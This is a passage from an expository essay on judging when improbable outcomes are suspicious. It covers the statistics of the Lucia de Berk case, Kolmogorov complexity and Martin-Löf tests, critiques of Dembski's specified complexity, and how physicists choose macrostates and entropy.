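Each slip in the Caputo case read "Democrat" or "Republican" regardless of what anyone suspected, but the prosecution of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk depended on which incidents counted as suspicious, a much less certain category. After a child died in her care, hospital officials looked back for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations. A court convicted her in 2003, and an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004. During the first trial, the statistical expert Henk Elffers testified to a probability of 1 in 342 million that so many incidents would fall on her shifts by chance.

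The first four columns of the table give the data he used, as corrected in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010). The last column gives the probability of at least the observed number of incidents on her shifts if incidents fall on shifts at random.

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Probability |
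|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

The children's hospital had drawn attention to de Berk because of these same incidents. To allow for this, Elffers multiplied the first probability by 27, the number of nurses on the ward. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together.

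Multiplying p-values in this way is a mistake. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, imagine a nurse who works on 100 wards and has an ordinary p-value of about 1/2 on each. The product is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so a nurse could look like a murderer just by changing wards often. Fisher's method for combining independent p-values accounts for how many there are. Applied to Elffers's three figures, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million instead of 1 in 342 million.

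Meester and colleagues also object to the number 27, because Elffers could equally well have allowed for every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands, and no level was uniquely correct. They compare the case to a lottery won by a man in the Da Costastraat in Leiden. We can calculate the probability that someone on his street, in his city or in his province would win, but we would be choosing the group only because the winner belongs to it.

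The result depends heavily on the model, even with the same counts. Elffers assumed that every nurse had the same probability of an incident on every shift. Gill and colleagues allowed some nurses to experience or report more incidents than others, for example because they call a doctor more readily. They also combined the wards. The probability that an innocent nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would have at least 14 incidents then rose to 1 in 49.

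No statistical model could correct the incident counts. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified certain incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. Gill and colleagues add that investigators discarded incidents outside her shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and relied largely on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for. The number of incidents on her shifts therefore partly reflected how much people already suspected her.

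Classifying a few events differently would have greatly changed the probability. Suppose two of the eight incidents at the children's hospital had been ordinary medical events, and investigators had missed three incidents on other nurses' shifts. De Berk would then have been present at six of nine incidents. The probability of at least six would be about 1 in 2,700 instead of 1 in 9 million, and multiplying by 27, as Elffers did, would raise it to about 1 in 100.

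De Berk won an acquittal at a retrial in 2010. For future cases, Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the people involved in an investigation. If medical experts don't know who was on duty, they have to decide which deaths are suspicious before anyone counts how many happened during the suspect's shifts.

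## Can an outcome be special because it is easy to describe?

Two words, "all heads", completely describe a run of a hundred heads. Most sequences of a hundred tosses have no description much shorter than a list of the tosses. A short description might make an outcome special even if nobody predicted it, because someone could easily have thought of it beforehand. But we need a way to measure the length of a description. One speaker in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* notes that the phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, including spaces, so it is no shorter than a list of the 41 tosses it describes.

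### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using computer programs as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that prints it. Computers store programs as 0s and 1s, so we can measure a program's length in bits and compare it with the sequence's length, which is one bit per toss.

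Devine (2009), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, gives the example of 200 coin tosses. A program that prints a jumbled sequence generally has to contain all 200 results. A program that prints 200 heads needs only an instruction to repeat and the number 200, which takes 8 bits. Not counting the instructions, the second program is 192 bits shorter.

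Very few sequences have short programs, because there are very few short programs. There is one string of 0s and 1s with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, which makes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 strings with fewer than n − k bits. Each string, run as a program, prints at most one sequence. So fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ sequences of n tosses has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For 100 tosses, fewer than one sequence in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, whatever the programming language.

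According to a comment by the mathematician Peter Gács, quoted in Bienvenu and Shen's *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Laplace asserted without proof that the regular outcomes of a given length form a small class even when taken together. The counting argument proves this if "regular" means having a short program.

We can therefore put every sequence that a program shortens by more than 20 bits in one cell and all the others in another. The first cell is small, and its members are fixed before anyone tosses a coin. If the sequences are long enough, it includes strict alternation and a block of heads followed by an equal block of tails, which counting heads would not single out.

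Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, uses this idea to defend patterns that people notice afterwards. Suppose a sequence of a thousand tosses looks random until somebody points out that the third, sixth, ninth and so on alternate between heads and tails. A fair coin does this with probability 1 in 2³³². Shen argues that the pattern is simple enough that somebody could have named it in advance. We can allow for the other patterns they might have named by counting short programs. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so even if each described a different pattern with that probability, the chance of seeing any of them would be below 1 in 2²³¹. This is the Bonferroni correction, with the number of short descriptions as the number of tests.

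Shen also suggests tossing a coin a million times and compressing the results with an ordinary program such as gzip. However often you repeat this, you will never save more than 1%, because fewer than one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ can be compressed that much.

People who use this theory call sequences without short programs "random", which can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that whether a coin landed heads by chance depends on the process, such as whether somebody tossed the coin or placed it heads up. A fair coin can produce a hundred heads by chance, and the sequence is just as simple as if somebody had placed the coin heads up each time. Its simplicity is evidence against the fair model only because simple sequences are so rare under that model.

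### A bet that needs no prediction

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, recounts a puzzle from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A ruling party gets just over 99% of the vote in 30 elections in a row. In every second election, the third digit of its share matches a digit of π. If the elections were fair, each third digit was about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A $1 bet on those 15 digits at fair odds would have won 10¹⁵ dollars, but nobody would have thought to make it.

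Gács's solution is to bet on simplicity itself. For n coin tosses, the bettor pays $1 and receives

2ⁿ⁻ᴷ dollars,

where K is the sequence's prefix complexity given n. This is the length of its shortest program in a language where no program is the beginning of another, and where the program can look up n for free. The exponent, n − K, is the sequence's randomness deficiency. For trials other than fair coin tosses, log₂(1/P) replaces n, where P is the probability of the outcome.

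To check that the bet is fair, we multiply each payout by its probability, 2⁻ⁿ, and add up the results. This gives an average payout of

Σ 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁻ᴷ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ.

Imagine a computer that reads its program from the tosses of another fair coin and stops reading when the program is complete. The probability that it reads a particular program of K bits is 2⁻ᴷ. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the computer can't read two of them from the same tosses. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and the bettor gets back no more than $1 on average. The payout is an e-value, so a bet on a fair coin pays 2ᵐ dollars or more with a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵐ.

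Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi (1997), in *The Miraculous Universal Distribution*, describe a similar bet against a street hustler called Bob, who offers Alice $2 for every head and asks for $1 for every tail. If the coin is fair, she should make about $500 in a thousand tosses, but she suspects that he controls it. She adds a $1 side bet that pays 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᴷ dollars, where K is a version in which the program has to specify the number of tosses. If Bob makes every toss land tails, he wins $1,000 on the main bet and owes her roughly 10²⁹⁸ dollars on the side bet. If he is honest, he can expect to make a little money from the side bet.

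The side bet still involves a rival explanation. Gács notes that its payout is the likelihood ratio between a fixed alternative hypothesis, which gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, and the one we are testing. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, interprets a similar rival as a computer running a program written by tossing coins. Such a computer is far more likely to print a thousand heads than any particular jumble, because a short program can print the heads and coin tosses are more likely to produce a short program than a long one. So the bettor doesn't need to guess the pattern but does assume that simple patterns are the ones to look for.

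### All computable tests at once

Vitányi explains that no infinite sequence can pass every statistical test, because for each sequence there is a test that rejects only that sequence. This is a problem for defining a random sequence as one that passes every test. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who visited Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, solved it by restricting the tests to those a computer can carry out.

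A Martin-Löf test for coin tosses assigns each finite sequence a level. Among sequences of any given length, at most one in 2ᵐ can have level m or higher, and a program must be able to confirm eventually that a sequence has reached its level. For example, the level could be the number of heads before the first tail. One sequence in 1,024, or 2¹⁰, starts with at least ten heads, which is within the limit for level 10.

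Every such test has a program, so we can number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on. To combine them, we subtract 1 from the levels given by the first test, 2 from those given by the second, and so on, and then take a sequence's highest remaining level. After the subtraction, test number i gives level m or higher to at most one sequence in 2ᵐ⁺ⁱ. Adding these shares over all the tests gives

1/2ᵐ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵐ⁺² + 1/2ᵐ⁺³ + … = 1/2ᵐ,

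so the combination is also a valid test. If a sequence reaches level 50 on the fifth test, it reaches at least level 45 on the combined one.

A computer can also run a test that rejects only one particular jumble of a thousand tosses. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such tests, one for each jumble, and nearly all of them come so late in the list that the subtraction cancels their levels. The combined test allows contrived tests but penalizes them for being hard to specify.

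Kolmogorov complexity provides a combined test of this kind. Vitányi states that n − C − 1 is such a test, where C is the complexity given n, without the rule about the beginnings of programs. Kirchherr and colleagues explain that a sequence that fails a test must have a short description because we can identify it by its position in the list of sequences that fail. For example, about one in 7.3 billion sequences of a thousand tosses has 600 or more heads. Giving the position of one of these in the list takes about 33 fewer bits than writing out the tosses. The whole description is shorter than the tosses only if describing the test takes fewer bits than this saves.

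The combined test and the side bet measure slightly different things. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) distinguishes a deficiency whose average payout is limited from one that is limited only in how often it takes high values. The two definitions reject the same infinite sequences, so the distinction matters mainly for finite ones.

### Nobody can calculate complexity

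No program can calculate the complexity of every sequence. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that searches all sequences of a million tosses and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. The counting argument shows that such a sequence exists. The short program would therefore print a sequence that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

We can still find upper limits on a sequence's complexity. If we run all the short programs a step at a time, some will eventually print the sequence, and each one that does shows that the complexity is no greater than that program's length. But we can't in general know whether a shorter program will print it later.

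Kirchherr and colleagues make the side bet workable by having Bob pay according to the length of any program Alice can show him after the tosses. Her program can't be shorter than the shortest one, so the bet still favours Bob if the coin is fair. Alice can make money with any program that is short enough, even if it isn't the shortest.

A sequence can also be simple without looking simple. Vitányi's example, 01000110110000010100111001, looks like a record of coin tosses but is the start of a list of all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). Shen describes a more extreme case, a pseudorandom generator that turns a 1,000-bit seed into ten billion bits, so the output has a tiny complexity for its length. But if a widely believed mathematical assumption is true, no fast and simple test can distinguish such outputs from real coin tosses. The sequence is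 clearly special to somebody who sees the seed but looks like a jumble to everyone else. Low complexity therefore can't fully explain why ten sixes look odd, since people react only to patterns they can recognise.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language. Bayes, Bits & Brains' *Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a two-line Python program that prints a million digits of π. The program would be longer if it couldn't use an existing library to calculate the digits.

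The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. A program written in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it. The translator has the same length whatever the program prints, so switching languages changes complexities by no more than a constant. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a sequence of a million tosses, but it outweighs everything else for a sequence of ten.

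The table lists the lengths of some one-line Python programs at eight bits per character, including the line break that marks the end. Shorter programs may exist for the long sequences, so the savings are minimums.

| Sequence | Program | Bits in the program | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 heads | `print("H"*1000)` | 128 | 872 |
| HT, 500 times | `print("HT"*500)` | 128 | 872 |
| HHTHTTHTTH, 100 times | `print("HHTHTTHTTH"*100)` | 192 | 808 |
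| 10 heads | `print("H"*10)` | 112 | None |
| HHTHTTHTTH | `print("HHTHTTHTTH")` | 160 | None |

A run has to reach 121 heads before this kind of program is shorter than the run. Ten sixes take only 25.8 bits to record, or about three characters. The 15 digits of π in Levin's election take about 50 bits, or six characters, and even the two-line program with the library is much longer than that. More than two hundred elections would have to follow the pattern before that program was shorter than the digits.

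A more compact language would help, but it would also give its designer more influence over which short sequences count as simple. Suppose that in a new language the program 0 prints HHTHTTHTTH, and every other program is a 1 followed by an ordinary program. The new language can do everything the old one could, with programs one bit longer. But HHTHTTHTTH now has a complexity of 1, so the side bet pays 2⁹ = $512 for it. Choosing a language is much like choosing a prior over ways of rigging the coin. The likelihood ratio for ten heads was also 512 when we supposed earlier that anyone rigging a coin would choose all heads half of the time.

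Fixing the language before the tosses, like preregistration, makes the test valid but doesn't make it sensible. It prevents the worst abuse, which is adding a short name for the result after seeing it. Python's designers, for example, did not know what anyone's coin would do, and fewer than one sequence in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits in Python. But the same guarantee holds for someone who adopted the HHTHTTHTTH language before the tosses.

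The reply works better for long sequences. An observer who counts matches might use a language in which endless repetition of HHTHTTHTTH is the basic run. A short program can translate between that language and Python, so a thousand heads and a hundred repetitions of HHTHTTHTTH are special in both. The relabelling argument is therefore much weaker when the relabelling is simple. It is as strong as before for ten tosses, and for relabellings that follow a patternless list as long as the sequence.

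We could instead require that somebody specify the event before the observation, which would avoid having to define "simple", but Shen regards that requirement as problematic too. He also points out that a complex sequence can be suspicious because of what we already know. If today's thousand tosses repeat yesterday's, nobody will believe that they came from a fair coin, however complex yesterday's sequence was. He suggests conditional complexity, which lets a program use all the information available before the experiment.

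### A vocabulary for the case at hand

In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Yuri Gurevich and Grant Passmore consider conditional complexity but think there is a simpler way to include background knowledge. They describe a lottery in Georgia whose president, John, is married to Donna. About four million people buy more than ten million tickets. Donna buys three and wins. When John is accused of cheating, he replies that someone had to win, and that nobody would have complained if a stranger with three tickets had won, although the stranger had the same chance.

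Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help John's critics much. A general-purpose computing language contains nothing about John's family, so there is no reason to expect a shorter description of Donna's win than of a stranger's. Gurevich and Passmore instead write down the relevant background in a small logical vocabulary. They then look for an event that includes the actual outcome, has negligible probability in a fair lottery, and has a short definition in that vocabulary. If they find one, they reject the hypothesis that the lottery was fair. They rely on a looser version of Cournot's principle, under which people may specify the event afterwards if they do so independently of the result. They treat a short enough definition as independent because someone could naturally have written it beforehand.

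Their vocabulary for the lottery has a name for John and two properties a person can have: being a close relative of John and being a close friend of John. The event they choose is

{x : CloseRelativeOfJohn(x) or CloseFriendOfJohn(x)}.

If these relatives and friends bought 50 tickets between them, the probability that one of them wins is at most 1 in 200,000. This is greater than Donna's own chance, because the event also includes other wins that would have looked suspicious.

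This vocabulary coarse-grains the ticket owners into relatives, friends, people who are both, and everybody else. No formula in it can distinguish two people in the same group, so none can define a particular stranger's win. John's argument fails because he compares two people, while his critics compare a small circle of relatives and friends with several million strangers.

In a second example, the method favors a more probable event because its definition is shorter. A court draws 50 prospective jurors at random from a million people, and seven turn out to belong to a Facebook group of about 100 people that discusses the case. Gurevich and Passmore test the event that at least two jurors belong to the group, which has a probability of about 1 in 83,000. "At least seven" would be far less probable, but its definition is longer because, in their logic, saying that seven people are all different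 takes 21 separate statements that one person is not another. They mention a special symbol that would shorten such definitions, so the length of a definition again depends on the choice of notation.

The choice of vocabulary matters more. If we give every ticket owner a name, every possible winner has a short definition and the method can't single out Donna. If we leave out friendship, we might miss a friend's win. One speaker in the dialogue asks about the organiser's secret lover, whom the model would treat as a stranger. Gurevich and Passmore recommend a natural and "frugal" model, made if possible by someone who doesn't know who won. If everyone knows, the model builder should try to imagine not knowing. That can be very unreliable, as in the de Berk case, where some medical experts classified incidents as suspicious because de Berk had been present.

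Gurevich and Passmore acknowledge this "annoying freedom". They do not think theorists can remove it, but they hope that experiments, historical records and standardisation will reduce it. If lottery investigators used a standard list of relationships between organisers and winners, they could not add a new one to fit each winner. But the list would be sensible only because organisers who cheat tend to help people close to them. Requiring a short definition stops critics from inventing a complicated event to fit the result, but choosing the vocabulary for that definition still requires knowledge of how people cheat.

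### Specified complexity

William Dembski used a similar idea to argue for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause produced some features of living things. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he argued that we can infer design from an event that is very improbable and "specified", meaning it fits a pattern we can identify independently. For example, 200 heads in a row are specified, unlike a jumbled sequence of 200 tosses. He later applied this "specified complexity" to biological structures, including the flagellum, a tail that some bacteria use to swim.

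In Dembski's procedure, as Devine describes it, we first check whether natural laws explain a structure. If they don't, and the structure is specified and sufficiently improbable, we rule out chance and attribute the structure to design. Devine objects to the order of these steps. Most structures in nature are highly ordered, so it is easy to show that they are not purely random, and the serious question is whether natural laws or a designer explains them better. If we dismiss natural laws first, we attribute a structure to design by default whenever we don't yet know its natural cause.

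Devine also objects to measuring a specified outcome only by its improbability. He says that by Dembski's measure, 200 heads contain as much information as 180 heads mixed with 20 tails. But 200 heads can be compressed more, saving about 192 bits. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ sequences with 180 heads, so giving the position of one of them in a list takes 91 bits. That saves 109 bits, before counting the bits needed for the instructions. Devine recommends replacing Dembski's test with the universal Martin-Löf test.

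Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit found significant errors in Dembski's reasoning that neither chance nor natural laws can generate specified complexity, and saw no reason to accept the claim. Gurevich and Passmore object that Dembski's method often has no definite trial to test. A lottery has a list of possible winners and a probability for each, but for the origin of life it is unclear when the trial began, what the possible outcomes were or which probabilities we should reject.

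Dembski and his supporters later gave the idea a more exact form. The second edition of *The Design Inference*, written with Winston Ewert, replaces the earlier criterion with algorithmic specified complexity, as The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024) explains. The new measure is

log₂(1/P) − K,

where P is the probability of the outcome under a chance hypothesis and K is the length of its shortest description given some background knowledge. This is essentially randomness deficiency. *Order, Organization, and Randomness* calls it a "mathematically hybrid entity", because it combines a probability with a description length, but Gács's side bet combines them in the same way. Its defenders have shown that high scores are improbable if the chance hypothesis is true. That answers the complaint that "specified" was too vague to support a test.

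Another objection to the new measure is less convincing. The Panda's Thumb's *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026) recounts the philosopher Cosgrove's argument that a shortest program can't be compressed, so we can't distinguish it from a random string and can't tell whether an outcome has a high score. But we can run the program and see whether it prints the outcome. If it does, its length sets an upper limit on K and so a lower limit on the score, even if a shorter program exists.

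The harder problem is that P depends on which hypothesis we assume. A thousand heads score at least 872 if we assume a fair coin and use the Python program above. If we assume a coin with two heads, P is 1, log₂(1/P) is zero and the score can't be positive. A high score is therefore evidence against the assumed hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a designer was involved. Dembski's defenders can reply that P should account for any natural processes that might have produced the outcome. They would be right, but for a flagellum this means calculating a probability under evolution, and Devine argues that Dembski's method gives no reliable way to do this.

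## Are the macrostates of physics chosen or given?

Physicists group outcomes too, and their groups seem less arbitrary than a choice of programming language. An engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature, pressure and volume alone, without knowing the position or velocity of any molecule. If the grouping by temperature, pressure and volume comes from nature, a grouping of coin and dice outcomes might too.

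### A hundred molecules in a box

Suppose a box contains 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, independently of the others. As with 100 coin tosses, every exact arrangement has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, including the one with every molecule on the left. But about 10²⁹ arrangements have 50 molecules on each side, so an even split has a probability of about 8%.

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann measured the size of a macrostate by its entropy,

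S = k log W,

where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is a constant that converts the result into the units of thermodynamics. The entropy of "all on the left" is zero, because log 1 = 0. The entropy of an even split is about 66.8k. Real molecules can be anywhere in the box and move at many speeds, so we can't count their microstates one by one. W is then a volume in phase space, an abstract space in which each point fixes the position and momentum of every molecule.

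Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, uses this definition to explain why a gas released from one half of a box fills the whole. The volume available to each molecule doubles, so with 10²⁰ molecules W grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 10²⁰. Almost all microstates are spread out, although the laws of motion don't favour any particular spread-out microstate over any particular bunched-up one. A gas would need an extraordinarily special starting microstate to avoid spreading out.

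The mathematician Ernst Zermelo objected that a gas in a box must eventually return close to its starting state. Boltzmann replied that Zermelo was like a dice player who works out that a run of 1,000 ones has a nonzero probability, and decides that his dice are loaded because he has never seen such a run. The probability of that run is about 1 in 10⁷⁷⁸.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) points out that the largest macrostate doesn't always contain most of the microstates. With 100 molecules, an even split between left and right is the largest macrostate, but it covers only 8% of arrangements. We could call anything from 40 to 60 on the left "spread out", which covers 96% of arrangements, but someone has to pick those limits. With 10²⁰ molecules the limits hardly matter, because the probability that the share on the left differs from one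 half by more than a billionth is below 1 in 10⁸⁸.

None of this explains why we sort molecules by left and right. We could instead choose any arrangement with 50 molecules on each side and call a molecule "at home" when it is on the side where that arrangement puts it. If we sort by the number of molecules at home, the chosen arrangement has an entropy of zero, because it is the only one with all 100 at home. "All on the left" has 50 molecules at home, so it belongs to the largest macrostate. This is the same relabelling that turned heads and tails into matches and misses.

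### What an experimenter can control

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the physicist Jaynes (1992) held that entropy depends on the variables an experimenter chooses to measure or control. He argued that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either making a mistake.

Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 can dissolve in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. A box has A1 in its left half and A2 in its right half, and someone removes the wall between them. A chemist today would notice no change and say the entropy stayed the same, but a future chemist with Whifnium would say it rose by k log 2 per molecule.

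The future chemist can use this knowledge to get work from the argon. If a Whifnium piston replaces the wall, A2 passes through it but A1 can't, so A1 pushes the piston and does work. A piston made of a second imaginary element, which only A1 can pass through, lets A2 do work too. One mole of argon (about 40 grams) at room temperature would provide about 1,700 joules in total.

This example gives the relabelled molecules a physical meaning. If the 50 molecules whose home is on the left are A1 and the other 50 are A2, then "all at home" is the unmixed state. Today's chemist couldn't distinguish this state from any other even split, but the future chemist could prepare it and use it to run a machine.

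To today's chemist, that machine would seem to turn heat entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Jaynes therefore words the law carefully, saying that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it. He advises anyone who sees an apparent violation to look for a variable they have missed.

Real materials also allow a choice of variables. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, which is described by temperature and pressure in some experiments and by temperature, strain and electric polarisation in others. Each set of variables has its own entropy, so "the entropy of the crystal" has no meaning until we say which set we are using.

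Critics complained that this makes entropy subjective. Jaynes answered that the number of fish you catch is an objective fact, although it depends on what you know about fish. His examples support a limited kind of choice, in which chemists can decide which variables to use but not whether a piston will move. Jaynes also required the variables to have reproducible relations with one another, such as the equation linking a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The number of molecules at home has no such relations unless something physical, like solubility in Whifnium, distinguishes the molecules.

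### Different entropies, the same law

Recent work in quantum physics uses a more general quantity called observational entropy. If macrostate i has probability pᵢ and contains Wᵢ microstates, its value in units of k is

Σ pᵢ × (log(1/pᵢ) + log Wᵢ).

*Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) explains that the first term measures our uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in, and that the second is Boltzmann's count of the microstates in that macrostate.

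If all arrangements of the 100 molecules are equally probable, pᵢ is Wᵢ/2¹⁰⁰. The two terms then add up to log 2¹⁰⁰, or 69.3, for every cell of every partition. The observational entropy is therefore 69.3 whether we count molecules on the left, molecules at home or anything else, so we can't use it to choose between partitions.

The partitions give different entropies when some arrangements are more probable than others. If we know that every molecule is on the left, the observational entropy is 0 when we count molecules on the left and 66.8 when we count molecules at home. If the molecules then mix until all arrangements are equally probable, the entropy rises to 69.3 with either count. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025) describes such a situation in its subtitle, "Observation-dependent quantities, observation-independent laws".

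Physicists still have to pick a partition for each problem. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses three, each for a different setting. The first groups microstates by the state of a small system and the energy of its surroundings. The second groups them by how energy is distributed in space, which suits a material whose regions are approaching equilibrium with each other. The third groups them by total energy, which suits an isolated system after a sudden disturbance.

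### Predicting without the finer detail

Many physicists have said that a macrostate contains the microstates our instruments can't tell apart. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, argues that this is the wrong justification for coarse-graining. Some groupings that match what we can observe give no useful laws. Physicists who derive the laws of diffusion also don't check microscope resolution, or expect to revise their groupings when microscopes improve.

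Robertson proposes that a good grouping is one whose future we can predict without the detail it leaves out. She contrasts this with the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge, which is a definite quantity but not a useful one if we can predict its movement only by following each person and averaging again.

Her test compares two calculations. In one, we follow the full probability distribution over microstates and coarse-grain once, at the end. In the other, we coarse-grain after every small step. If both give the same answer, the detail discarded along the way made no difference. Such agreement also answers a complaint by Jaynes and others that entropy rises in these calculations only because physicists keep coarse-graining the distribution. It shows that entropy rises even if we coarse-grain only once.

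The test narrows the choice of grouping but doesn't always settle it. In a toy model by the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, a randomly chosen molecule changes sides at each step. If 70 of 100 molecules are on the left, the probability that this number falls to 69 is 70%, whichever molecules they are. So we can calculate the probabilities for the next number on the left without knowing the exact arrangement. The same is true of the number at home, which also has a 70% probability of falling to 69 if it is 70.

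Real molecules collide with each other and with the walls, which gives a physical reason to prefer one grouping over the other. The force on the left wall depends on how many molecules are near it, not on whether they are at home. Robertson accepts that human interests still have some influence on which patterns we find useful. A creature small enough to handle single molecules might not care about pressure. But she thinks this is true of science in general and doesn't make entropy more subjective than other physical quantities.

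### Nearly all and nearly none

Some physicists and philosophers think we can explain the behaviour of gases without giving every macrostate a meaningful probability. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, calls a behaviour typical if almost all initial conditions lead to it and atypical if almost none do. *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* illustrates the idea with 1,000 coin tosses. Sequences with 500 heads outnumber those with 300 by a factor of more than 10³⁵, so we should expect roughly 500. On this view, it matters only whether a share is near zero or one, and the exact size of the tiny share of sequences with 300 heads has no further meaning. Information theory uses a similar idea in its typical sets.

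A result can be typical in one respect and atypical in another. Nearly all sequences of 100 tosses have between 35 and 65 heads, but a run of 100 heads does not. Any irregular sequence is also atypical if we put it in a cell of its own, so we still need a reason to care about the number of heads.

"Nearly all" also depends on how we measure sets of microstates, and *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) examines what could justify one measure over another. Physicists normally use volume in phase space. They usually defend this choice by noting that the motion of the molecules can change the shape of a region but not its volume, so the same sets count as large at all times. *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* concludes that the laws of physics suggest this measure, but notes that the motion also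 leaves many other measures unchanged.

Hubert adds that the exact choice of measure matters little, because the same sets are typical under any measure that gives zero to every set of zero volume. That is guaranteed only for sets whose measure is exactly zero or one. Every sequence of 100 tosses has a positive probability for both a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so the same sets have probability zero for both. Yet the probability of 35 to 65 heads is 99.8% for the fair coin and about 1 in 70 billion for the biased coin.

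Another criticism is that counting microstates leaves out how they change. Frigg, in *Statistical mechanics, thermodynamics, and reduction*, describes the typicality account as dispelling questions about a system's dynamics instead of answering them. If molecules never moved, spread-out arrangements would be just as numerous, but a gas in the left half would stay there. Even moving molecules would stay there if they didn't interact and all traveled straight up and down. Defenders reply that such starting states are themselves atypical, which is plausible but very hard to prove for a realistic gas.

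### Reversing every velocity

Suppose 100 molecules start in a corner that takes up an eighth of the box and spread out until the gas looks uniform. If we then reversed all their velocities, each molecule would retrace its path and the gas would gather in the corner again. The laws of motion allow this because they work equally well in both directions of time. Josef Loschmidt raised this objection to Boltzmann in 1876.

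Reversing the velocities moves no molecule, so the gas looks just as uniform as before, but its microstate is now extremely unusual. Because motion preserves phase-space volume, the microstates that will put the gas in the corner at a given later time take up exactly as much of phase space as those with the gas there now. For molecules that don't interact, that is 8⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total, or about 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰. Someone who knows only the macrostate would be right to expect that the gas won't return to the corner, but it will.

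Hiura and Sasa (2019), in *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Irreversibility*, study a model that we can picture as an endless row of coins with markers in some of the gaps. At each step, every coin moves one place to the right and turns over if it passes a marker. If a share m of the gaps have markers, each step multiplies the excess of heads over tails by 1 − 2m. With markers in a tenth of the gaps, the excess shrinks by a fifth at each step.

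Now suppose that all the coins start as heads and that a fair toss decides whether each gap has a marker. After one step about half the coins show tails. After ten steps the row still looks like a record of fair tosses, and only someone who could see the markers could tell that it came from a row of heads. But if the coins then move ten places to the left, each one passes the same markers again, which undoes every turn, and the whole row shows heads.

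Hiura and Sasa proved that the rule for the excess of heads holds for every starting state that is random in Martin-Löf's sense. They also found that reversing a random state gives one that is not random. In the coin example, the reversed state is not random because the arrangement of the coins fits the markers too well.

Experimenters can do something similar with atomic nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets. In Erwin Hahn's spin-echo experiment of 1950, the nuclei drifted out of step until their combined magnetism disappeared. A radio pulse then made them realign, and the magnetism returned. Some critics took this to refute coarse-graining. Robertson replies that it shows only where the method fails, because here the discarded detail determines what happens next. The theorems about observational entropy include a similar condition. According to *Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible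 Endogenous Quantum Histories* (2026), observational entropy can't fall during a step that starts with no hidden detail, meaning that all microstates within each macrostate are equally probable. A gas that has just left a corner doesn't meet that condition.

### From gases to coins

The choice of cells matters far more for ten coins than for a gas. If we widen "ten heads" to "at least nine heads", the cell grows from one sequence to eleven, and its probability rises from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Making a gas's macrostate eleven times as large adds only 2.4k to its entropy, whereas the entropy of 10²⁰ molecules rises by about 7 × 10¹⁹k when they spread into twice the volume. Physicists can therefore disagree about where one macrostate ends and still make the same predictions.

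Ordinary coins also lack anything like a piston. If they were magnets with their north poles on the heads side, a compass could respond to the number of heads, and counting heads would be justified in the same way as measuring pressure. But after ordinary coins land, nothing depends on how many show heads unless someone has bet on the result.

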